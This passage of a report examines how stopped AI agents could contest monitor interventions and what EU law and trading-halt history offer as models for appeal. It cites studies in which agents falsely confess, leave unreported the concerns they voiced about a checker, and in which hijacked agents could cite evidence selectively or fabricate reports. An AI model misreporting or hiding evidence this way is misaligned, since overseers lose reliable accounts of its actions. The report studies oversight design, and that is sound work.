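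A stopped agent's confession that it misused its access may be weak evidence that the intervention was right. The hypothetical monitor at the start of the report made 1,094 interventions, of which 95 were right and 999 were wrong. If every rightly stopped agent confessed when a reviewer asked about misuse, and wrongly stopped agents confessed as often as GPT-5.6 Sol did in Claude Code (41% of the time), the reviewer would receive 95 true confessions and about 410 false ones. A confession would then raise the chance that the intervention was right from 9% to only 19%.

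With Claude Sonnet 5's rate of 3.5%, there would be about 35 false confessions, and a confession would raise the chance to 73%. The value of a confession therefore depends heavily on the model. It also depends on the surrounding software. In the tests, Grok 4.5 confessed falsely in 29% of runs in Claude Code but 43% in OpenCode, another coding tool. These figures come from accusations about finished work. The rates could be quite different for agents accused of security violations, and few reviewers will know the right rate for the agent they are reviewing.

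An agent's silence is no more reliable. Across all of Gomez's runs, the monitor found that agents expressed a concern about the checker in 44% of cases, but they mentioned one in their submitted answers in only 12%. A reviewer who took silence as acceptance would miss the concerns that agents didn't report.

An intervention notice can also do harm if it reads like an accusation. Suppose the shop's monitor tells the agent that its update has compromised the servers. If the agent still has access to some of them, it might try to make amends by removing a good update. A safer notice would identify the action the monitor stopped and tell the agent to leave completed work alone until someone has reviewed it. Mao and colleagues found that harm was greatest when an accusation came from someone in authority, so a reviewer should also avoid questions that assume the agent is guilty.

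### Evidence without argument

One compromise would let the agent point to evidence but not argue from it. The shop's agent could fill in a form with the signal it disputes, the relevant record and where that record is stored. For the unfamiliar address, it might name the company's register of data centres. The reviewing software would fetch the register itself and check the address without reading any explanation from the agent, so a persuasive excuse could not affect the result.

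An agent could still choose its evidence selectively. A hijacked agent could point to the calendar entry and leave out the log of stolen passwords, so the reviewer would have to look at other records too. The agent must also be unable to alter the record it cites. If the shop's agent can edit the calendar, it could have added the update at 1:59 a.m. Gomez warns that agents can fabricate reports and says reviewers need to verify the reports' content and origin.

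Alternatively, the agent could object through its operator. It would collect the relevant records and draft a challenge, and the operator would decide whether to submit it. The operator could add context and discard weak complaints, and a person would remain responsible for the challenge. But a challenge drafted at 2 a.m. would have to wait until the shop's operator woke up. The agent would also have another person to persuade, and an operator who approves nearly every permission request may do the same with complaints.

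In *Deliberative Curation*, Johnson (2026) proposes a more formal system for agents that jointly write and review a shared knowledge base. An agent that breaks the rules faces increasingly severe sanctions: a warning, slower access, suspended privileges and finally a ban. Many agents keep no memory between sessions, so a warned agent may not know about the warning in its next session. The protocol therefore enforces sanctions in software and lets agents and operators look up their current status. For more severe sanctions, it also notifies the operator, who can pause the agent, fix the problem and resume.

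Johnson treats a broken agent differently from a hostile one. If an agent's errors look random, the system quarantines it, giving its votes less weight and moving its contributions to the back of the queue. Quarantine moves the agent towards a ban only if nobody repairs it in time. The distinction is sensible but hard to draw from behaviour alone. An agent with an out-of-date price list would make the same kind of error every time, so Johnson's test could misclassify it as hostile.

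Agents with a good enough record can dispute an entry in the knowledge base by giving a reason and evidence. Reviewers who weren't on the original panel then decide the case. The agent's reputation improves if the dispute succeeds and suffers if it fails, and each agent can file only a limited number of disputes. Similar rules for objections to interventions would discourage agents from appealing every intervention.

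These rules would need a change before they could protect an agent from a wrongful sanction. Johnson calculates an agent's reputation as

*r* = α / (α + β),

where α and β both start at 1, good outcomes add to α, and bad outcomes, including sanctions, add to β. If each outcome counts as one, an agent with eight good outcomes and two bad ones has a reputation of 9/12, or 0.75. Suppose agents need 0.70 to file a dispute. One mistaken sanction would lower this agent's reputation to 9/13, or 0.69, and take away its right to complain about the mistake. The system could avoid this by not counting a sanction until the time for challenging it had passed. Johnson's simulation of 100 agents did not exercise the sanctions or the limits on disputes, so there is no evidence yet of how well they work.

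### Disagreement without resistance

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, separates disagreement from resistance. Claude may strongly disagree with a form of oversight through legitimate channels, and it may refuse to take part in something it finds morally abhorrent, but it must not lie, sabotage the work or try to escape. Under the constitution, Claude should also raise concerns before starting a task if it can, since abandoning a job halfway, as with the shop's half-updated servers, may do more harm than finishing it or never starting.

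The constitution is less definite about who will hear an objection. Anthropic promises to "try to develop means by which Claude can flag disagreement with us", without committing to a specific procedure. In Claude Code, Claude can tell the user that a block seems mistaken, but during an unattended run nobody is there to read the message.

Anthropic acknowledges that it may be imposing restrictions it would regret if it could verify that Claude was trustworthy. It still asks Claude not to undermine them, because training may have given a model mistaken beliefs or flawed values without the model being aware of it. On this view, an agent's confidence that a block is wrong can justify objecting to the block but not getting around it.

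### The argument from AI rights

Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue for hearings on different grounds. They consider hypothetical future AI systems that the law recognises as natural persons, and say that current language models do not meet the leading criteria for personhood. Such a person would have a right to continuity of existence, but a reversible suspension that preserved its weights and state would restrict only its liberty. The authorities could therefore suspend a dangerous AI person first and hold a hearing afterwards, as they can with human quarantine. A board of humans and AI persons would decide whether to restore it. Because the suspended AI person would be unconscious, a representative it had chosen in advance could speak for it. The decision would be open to appeal and reviewed regularly, and the government might have to justify each extension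 of the suspension. Alexander and Simon argue that these protections are compatible with a mandatory off-switch and could make AI persons more willing to accept one, since they would have less to lose by being switched off.

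## What European law requires when an automated decision is contested

No AI system has a right to a hearing under European law today, although the AI persons that Alexander and Simon imagine would have one. An agent therefore cannot appeal, sue or complain to a regulator. Only the people and companies that an intervention affects can do so. When a monitor cuts off the online shop's update agent, for example, the shop, one of its employees or one of its customers might have a claim.

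Legislators wrote the main laws with loan applicants, social media users and delivery riders in mind, so an operator whose agent has been stopped has to find one of these that also covers its case.

### Who can contest a decision under the GDPR

Article 22 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must still let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide its own safeguards.

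Only living people have these rights, so the shop, which is a company, cannot use Article 22. A freelance developer with an account in her own name can, if losing her agent affects her seriously enough. Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, one factor is whether the effect is prolonged or permanent. One blocked force-push would not have such an effect, but a lasting ban from the tool she earns her living with might well be serious enough.

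Employees are an intermediate case. When Anthropic suspended the accounts of about 70 people at the agricultural technology company, each of them had rights under the GDPR. But most of the loss fell on their employer, and a court might not find that losing a work tool for a few days significantly affected any of them.

Article 22 also doesn't specify who should review the decision, how much evidence is enough or what must happen if the person is right. The GDPR's general rules give a company one month to respond to a request, which it can extend by two months if the request is complex. A person can separately demand that a company correct inaccurate data about them, which would help if a wrong input had caused the block.

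Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have made the right more useful. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, a security vendor that supplies risk scores on freelancers might be making the decision, even though its client's software does the blocking. In February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. Under this ruling, an AI company could still keep its detection methods from attackers, but it could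 not decide on its own to refuse someone an explanation.

Article 22 may soon change. The European Commission proposed rewriting it in November 2025, and the digital rights network EDRi objected in its *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the new version would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a draft that member states discussed in April kept the prohibition but added that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. This addition would let companies automate more decisions, but people could still contest them, because the right to contest applies to decisions made under the contract exception.

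Member states agreed on their negotiating position in October. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks will begin once the European Parliament has agreed on its own. The 2016 text therefore still applies.

### What counts as real human involvement

Because Article 22 covers only decisions that software makes alone, a company can avoid it by involving a person. The lawyer Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* sets out the usual test for whether that involvement is enough. The person must have the power to review the software's result on its merits and to change it, and must use that power.

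If the human involvement is real, the right to human intervention also does not apply, since a human has already reviewed the case. A European freelancer who received a notice like Belo's might therefore have no right under Article 22 to another review if staff really had checked the signals.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined this kind of claim in April 2023, in lawsuits by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud, and it said that employees had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court found that the review was little more than symbolic. The employees worked in Kraków and had not spoken to the drivers, and Uber had not shown what qualifications they had or how they had weighed the software's findings. The court therefore treated the deactivations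 as automated decisions and ordered Uber to explain them. It did not accept that trade secrets justified withholding an explanation.

Ola's case was about scores. The company calculated a fraud probability for each driver and used it, along with an earnings profile, in allocating rides. The court ordered Ola to explain these too, so a driver did not have to lose an account before the law applied.

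The Uber ruling is useful to anyone who receives a notice such as "our team has reviewed your account", because Uber had to prove that its review was real. An AI company in the same position would have to show who looked at the case, what they saw and whether they could have rejected the automated decision. But a Dutch appeal ruling doesn't bind courts in other countries, and neither company's drivers were operating AI agents.

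Under the European authorities' guidelines, too, a company cannot avoid Article 22 through token human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Levitina (2024) argues in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that European law does not adequately address the quality of human oversight. A reviewer with every formal power can still get most cases wrong, and the rules hardly address this.

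### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, regulates online services that carry or store what their users provide. Unlike the GDPR, it protects companies as well as people. It places more duties on some types of service than on others, so an operator's legal position depends on which type of service its AI company provides.

The Digital Services Act requires all the services it covers to explain in their terms why they may restrict a user. According to a summary by the European Parliament, the terms should also cover any algorithmic decision-making and human review used in moderation, and the rules of the complaint procedure.

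Article 17 also requires a hosting service, which stores information at a user's request, to give specific reasons if it suspends an account because the user's content was illegal or broke its terms. Its explanation must include the facts it relied on, the rule it applied, whether it used automated means and how the user can object. A notice like Belo's, which named no rule, would not meet this requirement.

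Article 20 applies only to online platforms, meaning hosting services that also spread users' information to the public, and it exempts small companies. A platform must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after its decision. According to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, the platform must reverse the decision without undue delay if the complaint shows that the user's conduct did not warrant the measure. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not leave them to software alone.

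So the DSA lets a platform suspend first and involve a human afterwards, but only if the user complains.

Under Article 21, a user who loses the complaint or skips it can go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. The user pays little or nothing, and the platform has to take part in good faith. But the decision does not bind the platform, and the body normally has 90 days to reach it. An operator whose agent handles daily orders would have to find another supplier long before then.

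### How often the outside bodies side with users

The European Commission has reported that dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about content on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body based in Dublin, reported in its first transparency report in 2025 that more than three-quarters of its roughly 1,500 decisions went against the platform.

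That second figure includes default decisions, in which the body rules for the user because the platform has not supplied the content in dispute. A default shows that the platform did not cooperate, but not that its original decision was wrong. If *d* is the share of decisions made by default and *o* the overturn rate in the cases that the body actually examined, then

share decided for the user = *d* + (1 − *d*) × *o*.

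Suppose users win 75% of decisions. If half are defaults, the body overturns 50% of the cases it examines. If 70% are defaults, it overturns only about 17%. The same 75% could therefore come from platforms that are wrong in half of disputed cases or from platforms that are usually right but slow to answer. Anyone using these figures as evidence of a platform's accuracy needs to exclude the defaults first.

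Even then, the rate would cover only disputed decisions, as Anthropic's overturn rate does, and most of those would concern posts and videos. It would be a poor guide to how often an operator would succeed in contesting a monitor's decision to stop an agent. A dispute body can read a deleted post and compare it with the rules, but to judge whether the monitor was right, it would need the agent's logs and some idea of what the operator had authorised.

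### Oversight and explanation under the AI Act

The main duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" AI systems. According to the National Law Review, the listed stand-alone high-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The list doesn't include a monitor that blocks a shop's coding agent.

Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. If the shop used an agent to screen job applicants, this article would require that somebody be able to stop it, but it wouldn't help the shop argue that a stop had been a mistake.

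Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation. Someone who suffers a serious adverse decision based on the output of a system the Act lists as high-risk can ask the organisation using it what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. For example, a job applicant could ask this of a shop that rejected them based on such a system's output. The article doesn't require anyone to reconsider the decision, so the applicant would have to take the explanation to a court or rely on another law.

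The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed Article 14 and most other high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment did not change Article 86, which therefore applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date under *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application*.

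However, the amendment also postponed most of Article 6, the provision that makes a listed system "high-risk". A company that receives a request for an explanation today could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. The applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list, and that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted it delayed. Both readings seem arguable, and a court will have to decide between them.

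### Human decisions and deadlines for platform workers

The strictest rules protect people who find work through apps. The Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), covers translation and care work as well as ride-hailing and food delivery.

Suppose a freelance translator gets her jobs through a platform and uses an agent to collect files and upload drafts. The platform's software detects uploads at 3 a.m. and flags her account as a bot. Under Article 10(5), the software may not suspend her, because a human being must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The article contains no exception for emergencies, so a platform that wants to suspend an account at 3 a.m. needs somebody on duty to make the decision. *Delegation Rights* would give the software more latitude, by allowing a temporary suspension of an agent before full review.

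If a person does suspend her, Article 11 requires the platform to send her written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect. It must also name a contact person with the training and authority to discuss the facts. If she asks for a review, the platform must answer in writing within two weeks, with enough detail to justify its answer. These rights apply whether software made the decision or only supported it, so unlike those in Article 22 of the GDPR, they still apply when a human has been involved.

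If the suspension infringed her rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of adopting the decision or, where that is impossible, pay adequate compensation. But the platform has two weeks from her request to answer her, so on a literal reading the correction can be due before the answer. If she makes her request on the tenth day after the decision, the correction is due on day 14 and the answer on day 24.

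Under the directive, platforms must also give the people who check the software the authority to override automated decisions, and may not dismiss or discipline them for doing their job. Courts can order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential information if the court can protect it.

Article 11 excludes operators who are "business users", which in EU law means traders, including self-employed people, who offer goods or services to consumers through an online intermediary. If the translator sells to private customers through the platform, she may therefore have no right to a review under the directive, but a human must still decide on her suspension. The shop cannot use the directive at all, because the directive protects only individuals who do the work.

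Most workers do not yet have these rights in practice. A directive requires member states to pass laws, and a worker generally can't enforce it against a private company until her country has passed them. The deadline was 2 December 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had passed the necessary laws by late November, and eight countries had not published a draft. The Commission can take late countries to court, but that takes time.

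The pending GDPR changes could affect these workers too. Ponce Del Castillo (2026) argues in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe’s Digital Safeguards* that weaker rules on access and transparency would leave the directive's rights in place but make violations harder to prove. The translator may need the platform's records to show that her agent did nothing forbidden, so a right to a review would help her less if she had no right to see them.

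### A company locked out of its AI service

Suppose the online shop is in Spain and Anthropic suspends all the shop's accounts overnight. The DSA is the remaining law that could apply, because the shop is not a natural person, its AI supplier is not a labour platform, and the monitor that flagged it is not on the high-risk list.

In *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), Anthropic accepts that the DSA covers "certain features" of Claude.ai, its chat service, which an Irish subsidiary provides in the EU. The overview of Anthropic's DSA report says that other aspects of Claude.ai fall outside the law but doesn't list them. It includes action against whole accounts among the measures for the covered features.

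The distinction probably depends on whether information reaches the public. A chat that a user publishes through a link looks like something an online platform spreads. The commands the shop's agent sends through the API are private. If those commands caused the suspension, Anthropic could reasonably argue that Articles 20 and 21 do not apply, in which case the shop would have no right to a complaint procedure or an outside dispute body.

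Whether Article 17 applies is harder to settle, because a service can count as hosting without making content public. Storing a customer's chats and files at the customer's request sounds like hosting, although generating answers does not. If a regulator or court agreed that the AI service was hosting, the shop would be entitled to proper reasons for the decision, even without a formal way to dispute it. The shop could raise the question in a complaint to Spain's DSA regulator, which can pass the complaint to its Irish counterpart.

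The law best suited to a suspended business is a less well-known 2019 regulation on how online platforms treat the firms that sell through them. Under its Article 4, a platform that suspends a seller must give reasons and let the seller clarify the facts through a complaint procedure. If the platform withdraws the suspension, it must reinstate the seller without undue delay and restore its access to data. Suppose the shop's agent updates its prices on a marketplace every few minutes, and the marketplace's fraud software suspends the shop. The shop could use this law against the marketplace, but not normally against Anthropic, which sells the shop a tool and does not connect it with consumers.

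Member states want to repeal parts of this regulation, as the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* explains. The April draft described by the Council of the EU would keep the articles on suspensions and complaints in force until the end of 2032.

The shop's employees might have more recourse than the shop, because any of them whose named account Anthropic suspended can ask for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. That data might include the flags that led to the suspension. Anthropic has a month to reply and may withhold some of the data, so a request is more useful for a later lawsuit than for getting the agent running again.

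Otherwise the shop must rely on its contract. It can sue if Anthropic broke the agreement, but AI companies usually reserve broad powers in their terms to suspend customers who may have misused the service. A shop that depends on an agent would do better to negotiate a deadline for appeals before signing than to look for one in European law afterwards.

### Whether a proven error must change the system

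Most of these laws are about the single decision. They differ in what they require of the software that produced it.

| Law | Duty towards the single decision | Duty towards the system |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Let the person contest it; correct inaccurate personal data | No automatic duty, but a regulator can order changes |
| Digital Services Act | Reverse it if the complaint is justified | Publish error rates; the largest platforms must also reduce systemic risks |
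| AI Act | Explain it | From December 2027 at the earliest, fix high-risk systems that break the Act's rules |
| Platform Work Directive | Correct it or pay compensation | Take the steps necessary to avoid such decisions in future |

The GDPR's preamble states that companies should correct the causes of inaccurate data and minimise the risk of errors in profiling, but a preamble only guides the interpretation of a law and creates no duty by itself. Under the DSA, a platform can comply with Article 20 by promptly reversing each mistaken decision, even if it keeps making the same mistake. Embarrassment over its published error rate might lead it to change the software. The AI Act's duty to take corrective action applies when a system does not meet the Act's requirements, but a system can meet them all and still be wrong about an individual applicant.

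Only the Platform Work Directive requires a platform to address the system behind an individual error. Once a decision has infringed a worker's rights, the platform must "in any event" take steps to prevent such decisions, even if it has corrected the original one or compensated the worker. These steps include, "if appropriate", changing the software or ceasing to use it. Under Article 10, the same duty can arise without a complaint. Platforms must evaluate the effects of their automated systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part, and must act if they find that decisions infringed workers' rights or that there is a high risk of discrimination.

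If a labour platform used a monitor like the shop's on the translator, the correction required would depend on what caused the error. If the monitor flagged her account because its list of known addresses was out of date, the platform might only need to update the list. If every signal was accurate and the score still pointed to the wrong person, the platform would have to look at the monitor's weights or threshold.

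The duty applies when a decision infringes a worker's rights, which an honest mistake may not always do. A court would have to decide, for example, whether suspending the translator on a false suspicion breached her contract or her data protection rights. The scope of "such decisions" is also unclear. It could mean suspending this translator again, suspending anyone for uploads at night, or every wrongful suspension the software supports. On the widest reading, no threshold could satisfy the law, because any threshold that catches some fraud will also flag some honest workers. The words "if appropriate" suggest that lawmakers did not intend this, but the directive sets no acceptable error rate.

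Enforcement could be serious where countries have passed the necessary laws. Data protection authorities supervise Articles 7 to 11 as far as they concern personal data, and fines can reach the GDPR maximum of €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### The American rule for federal agencies

The United States has no general equivalent of these laws for private companies, but it has a rule for federal agencies. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which replaced the Biden administration's version. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must give affected individuals timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. They had a year to comply and must stop using high-impact AI that does not meet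 the requirements, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

An American who is wrongly refused a benefit by an agency's software may therefore be better placed than a European job applicant who can rely only on Article 86, which provides for an explanation but not an appeal. The memorandum doesn't regulate AI companies' decisions about their customers, so it wouldn't help the shop.

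The memorandum requires agencies to monitor their high-impact systems, but a successful appeal does not by itself oblige an agency to change the system. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) had recommended that agencies track how many challenges a system attracts and what they are about, and treat a high rate as a possible reason to redesign or retire the system. It also recommended that agencies keep records of each software version so that a reviewer could reproduce the original decision. Without such records, an agency that has updated its software since the decision may be unable to tell whether it has already fixed the error.

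## Stock-market trading halts: wrong interventions that changed the thresholds

Few platforms have yet had to correct their software as the Platform Work Directive demands, but American stock exchanges have been doing something similar for decades, largely in public. Software places most of the orders on these exchanges, and other software halts trading in a stock when its price moves too far too fast. On one day in August 2015 it halted trading more than a thousand times, and many of those halts seem to have made matters worse. The exchanges and their regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), then changed the rules and published their reasons.

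### How a halt works

On 6 May 2010 the prices of many American stocks collapsed and recovered within minutes. The exchanges responded with a rule that halted trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. *Circuit Breakers, Illiquidity, and the COVID-19 Crisis* (Moise, 2023) reports that the rule halted large stocks too often, sometimes because of mistaken trades. In April 2013 the exchanges began to replace the rule with a system called "limit up-limit down", which blocks trades at extreme prices before it halts trading.

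For each stock, the software calculates a reference price, normally the average price of trades over the past five minutes, and a band around it. If *r* is the reference price and *p* the permitted percentage, then

lower limit = *r* × (1 − *p*) and upper limit = *r* × (1 + *p*).

For stocks above $3, *p* is normally 5% for large companies and 10% for most others. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the example of a large company's stock with a reference price of $25. The stock's band runs from $23.75 to $26.25, and no trade may take place outside it.

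Suppose sellers cut their prices until the cheapest shares on offer cost $23.75. If nobody buys those shares and the sellers don't withdraw them within 15 seconds, the software halts trading in the stock on every exchange for five minutes. The exchange that lists the stock then restarts trading with an auction, which collects orders and matches them at a single price.

The short wait prevents most halts. In 2025, stocks reached the edge of their bands 97,195 times, but the software halted trading only 10,763 times.

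### The halts of 24 August 2015

On 24 August 2015, stock prices fell steeply as soon as the market opened. *Equity Market Volatility*, a research note by SEC staff, found that shares of more than 20% of S&P 500 companies fell to at least 10% below their previous closing price within 15 minutes.

InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* gives the note's count of 1,278 halts. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds whose own shares trade like a stock. The software therefore halted each of these products more than three times on average. (An executive at the exchange operator Bats later put the total at 1,529, according to Markets Media's *Exchanges Plan ‘Clearly Erroneous’ Revamp* (2016).)

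Not all of these halts were mistakes. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, traced the halts in funds to a surge in trading just as fewer firms were willing to take the other side, conditions in which a halt might help. But 60% of the halts came while prices were rising from their lows (Nadig, *Key Findings On SEC’s Aug. 24 Data Dump*, 2015). In those cases the software was probably delaying a recovery.

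The restart rules help explain why. NYSE Arca, which listed only exchange-traded products, limited how far a restart auction could move the price. The limit that day was 1% for products above $50, 2% for those between $25 and $50, and 5% for cheaper ones, according to the exchange's proposal in the Federal Register, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2015).

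Suppose that at 10 a.m. a fund's shares have fallen from $100 to $70, although the stocks it holds are worth $95 a share, and the software halts trading in the fund. Buyers would pay $95, but the auction can restart trading at no more than $70.70. That becomes the new reference price, and a 5% band around it caps trades at about $74.24. Bids reach this limit immediately, nobody wants to sell at that price, and the software halts trading again. If this keeps happening, the fund goes through five halts after the first before its price can reach $95. The software follows its rules correctly each time, but each new halt is based on a reference price that the previous restart set too low.

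InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* quotes a market participant who thought five minutes was too short for the underlying markets to settle. That may be true of some halts, but a longer halt alone would not have helped this fund, because the auction would still have stopped at $70.70.

On the same morning, bad data may also have prevented a halt that should have happened. A separate safeguard halts the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%. The published index fell only 5.2%, because it used Friday's closing prices for stocks that had not yet opened on the New York Stock Exchange. Calculated from live prices, the fall was about 8%, according to the part of the SEC note reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The error resembles the online shop's out-of-date address list, except that it made the danger look smaller.

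### How the exchanges changed the rules

The SEC's staff and economists studied what had gone wrong. The New York Stock Exchange also reviewed its own performance and hired the consultancy McKinsey to interview traders, as NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* describes. Three main changes followed.

| Change | Approved | In force |
|---|---|---|
| A better first reference price of the day | April 2016 | Due within three months |
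| Coordinated restart auctions with wider price limits | January and April 2017 | November 2017 |
| Narrower bands when the market opens | April 2019 | February 2020 |

The exchanges knew about the reference-price problem before August. James Angel, a professor at Georgetown University, had prepared an assessment for them that May, according to the LULD Plan's *Reports/Studies* page. If a stock opened without a trade, the software used the midpoint between the highest price a buyer offered and the lowest price a seller asked. For a rarely traded stock, both could be unrealistic. Suppose a smaller company's stock closed at $20 yesterday, and this morning the best buyer offers $12 while the best seller asks $40. The midpoint is $26. The opening band for such stocks was then 20%, so it would run from $20.80 to $31.20, and a seller who asked yesterday's closing price could set off a halt.

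The exchanges tested a remedy on past data, using the previous day's closing price instead. In the example, the band would run from $16 to $24. They found that the change would have prevented most halts, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Tenth Amendment* (2016). Most of the halts had been in stocks that weren't trading at the time, which is good evidence that they were unnecessary. Halts fell significantly after the change, and an SEC economist confirmed the effect. This correction has the best evidence of the three, because the exchanges could test it beforehand and measure it afterwards.

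The restart rules took longer to change. In December 2015 NYSE Arca admitted that its auction limits had been "too narrow" and proposed temporary limits of 3%, 5% and 10%. With the 3% limit, the fund in the example would still have needed three more halts to get from $70 to $95.

The lasting solution was for exchanges to extend the auction and widen the limits step by step when orders could not be matched within them, so the fund could restart at $95 without another halt. The amendment approved in the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017) also required other exchanges to wait for the listing exchange's auction, unless a technical fault prevented it. Previously, they could resume trading after ten minutes without waiting for the auction. Halts can now last longer but are less likely to repeat.

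Changing the opening bands was a harder choice. For the first 15 minutes of the day, the bands had been twice their normal width to allow for the usual volatility. This let through a disproportionate number of trades at mistaken prices. It also caused a burst of halts at 9:45, when the bands suddenly narrowed, and some traders said the narrowing had hindered the recovery on 24 August.

The exchanges proposed using the normal bands from the start of trading. Their tests on past data showed that stocks could then reach a limit or stop trading at the opening four times as often, and exchange-traded products three times as often. The exchanges argued that the real increase would be smaller because traders would adjust their offers to the new bands. The SEC accepted the risk of more halts in return for fewer bad trades in its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019).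 It thought that testing the prediction about traders in advance was impractical, and asked for an analysis after the change took effect.

Although the problem in August was too many halts, one of the remedies made the system stricter, because the bands had made errors in both directions. Traders waited four and a half years for the full correction, though the exchanges fixed some of the known faults much sooner.

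### What March 2020 showed about the new rules

The new opening bands took effect on 24 February 2020, just as the pandemic sell-off began. In March a separate safeguard, the market-wide circuit breaker, halted the whole market four times. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by exchanges and trading firms, examines what happened when trading resumed.

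Exchange-traded products were less likely to be halted again within five or thirty minutes if their exchange used auction limits that widened step by step. Nasdaq did not use such limits in March but has since adopted them. The lower rate of repeat halts supports the restart reform, although products listed on different exchanges may differ in other ways.

The evidence on the narrower opening bands is much weaker. Moise counted how often stocks and products in the large-company group fell to their lower limit, counting each security once a day. At the opening, the count rose from 0 between 1 January and 24 February to 384 from then until the end of April. But it also rose during the rest of the day, from 2 to 525, when this group's bands had not changed. The panic could therefore explain the increase at the opening too.

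Moise also found that prices reversed after 76% of halts in the large-company group and 79% of the others. The system's designers meant the 15-second wait for brief shortages of buyers or sellers, and the five-minute halt for real changes in a stock's value. By that standard, most of the halts happened for the wrong reason. But a reversal may also mean that the halt did some good by giving traders time to correct a bad price, so the share of reversals is not a false-positive rate.

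The two studies disagree about the effects of halts, but they examined different kinds. Moise linked halts in single stocks to higher trading costs, while the working group concluded that the market-wide halts had calmed trading without causing harm. Neither result is conclusive, because the individually halted stocks may already have been in more trouble than others, and the working group included the exchanges that run the market-wide system.

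The working group's history of the market-wide thresholds also shows how correcting one error can lead to the opposite one. The exchanges originally set these thresholds in points of the Dow Jones index, not percentages, so they became stricter as the index rose. In October 1997 a fall of 350 points, by then only 4.5%, caused the first market-wide halt. Most people thought it unnecessary, and the exchanges raised the lowest threshold to 10%. In May 2010 the market fell about 9% without triggering a halt, so the exchanges lowered the threshold to 7%. Using percentages was a clear improvement, but the later changes are harder to judge because each responded mainly to a single day's fall.

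The exchanges now publish figures every quarter and a longer assessment every year. Halts of single stocks rose by 22.5% in 2025, but the LULD Operating Committee saw no need to change the price bands. Its report breaks the halts down by time of day, type of security and volatility, but not by whether they were justified, so readers cannot tell how many of the additional halts were mistakes.

### Disputes over individual trades

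A five-minute halt is usually over before anyone could review it, but traders can dispute a trade made at an obviously wrong price. For example, if someone means to sell a share for $100 but types $10, the exchange may cancel the trade or adjust its price.

On the MIAX Pearl exchange, only members, such as brokers, can ask for a review, so an ordinary investor has to go through a member. The exchange's request form, *Clearly Erroneous Error Review or Appeal* (2023), requires members to ask within 30 minutes of the trade. A member who loses has 30 minutes from the ruling to appeal. Both requests go to the exchange's regulatory division.

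At another exchange, IEX, an official reviews cases under the *Clearly Erroneous Rule* and can require both sides to submit supporting evidence within 30 minutes. Either side can ask to see what the other has submitted. Belo and tanwe had no comparable way to see the evidence against them.

The exchanges also publish numerical guidelines for these reviews. In 2015 a trade could count as clearly erroneous if its price was at least 3% away from the last price for stocks above $50, 5% for stocks between $25 and $50, and 10% for cheaper stocks. These guidelines conflicted with the bands. A large company's stock at $100 could trade at $96, inside its 5% band, and the exchange could still cancel the trade under the 3% guideline. A firm that had made a second trade to protect itself against the first might have to undo the second at a loss.

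In September 2022 the SEC approved a rule that limited reviews of whether trades were clearly erroneous where the Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) price bands already offered similar protection. The LULD Plan's website lists no clearly erroneous trades for the last quarter of 2024.

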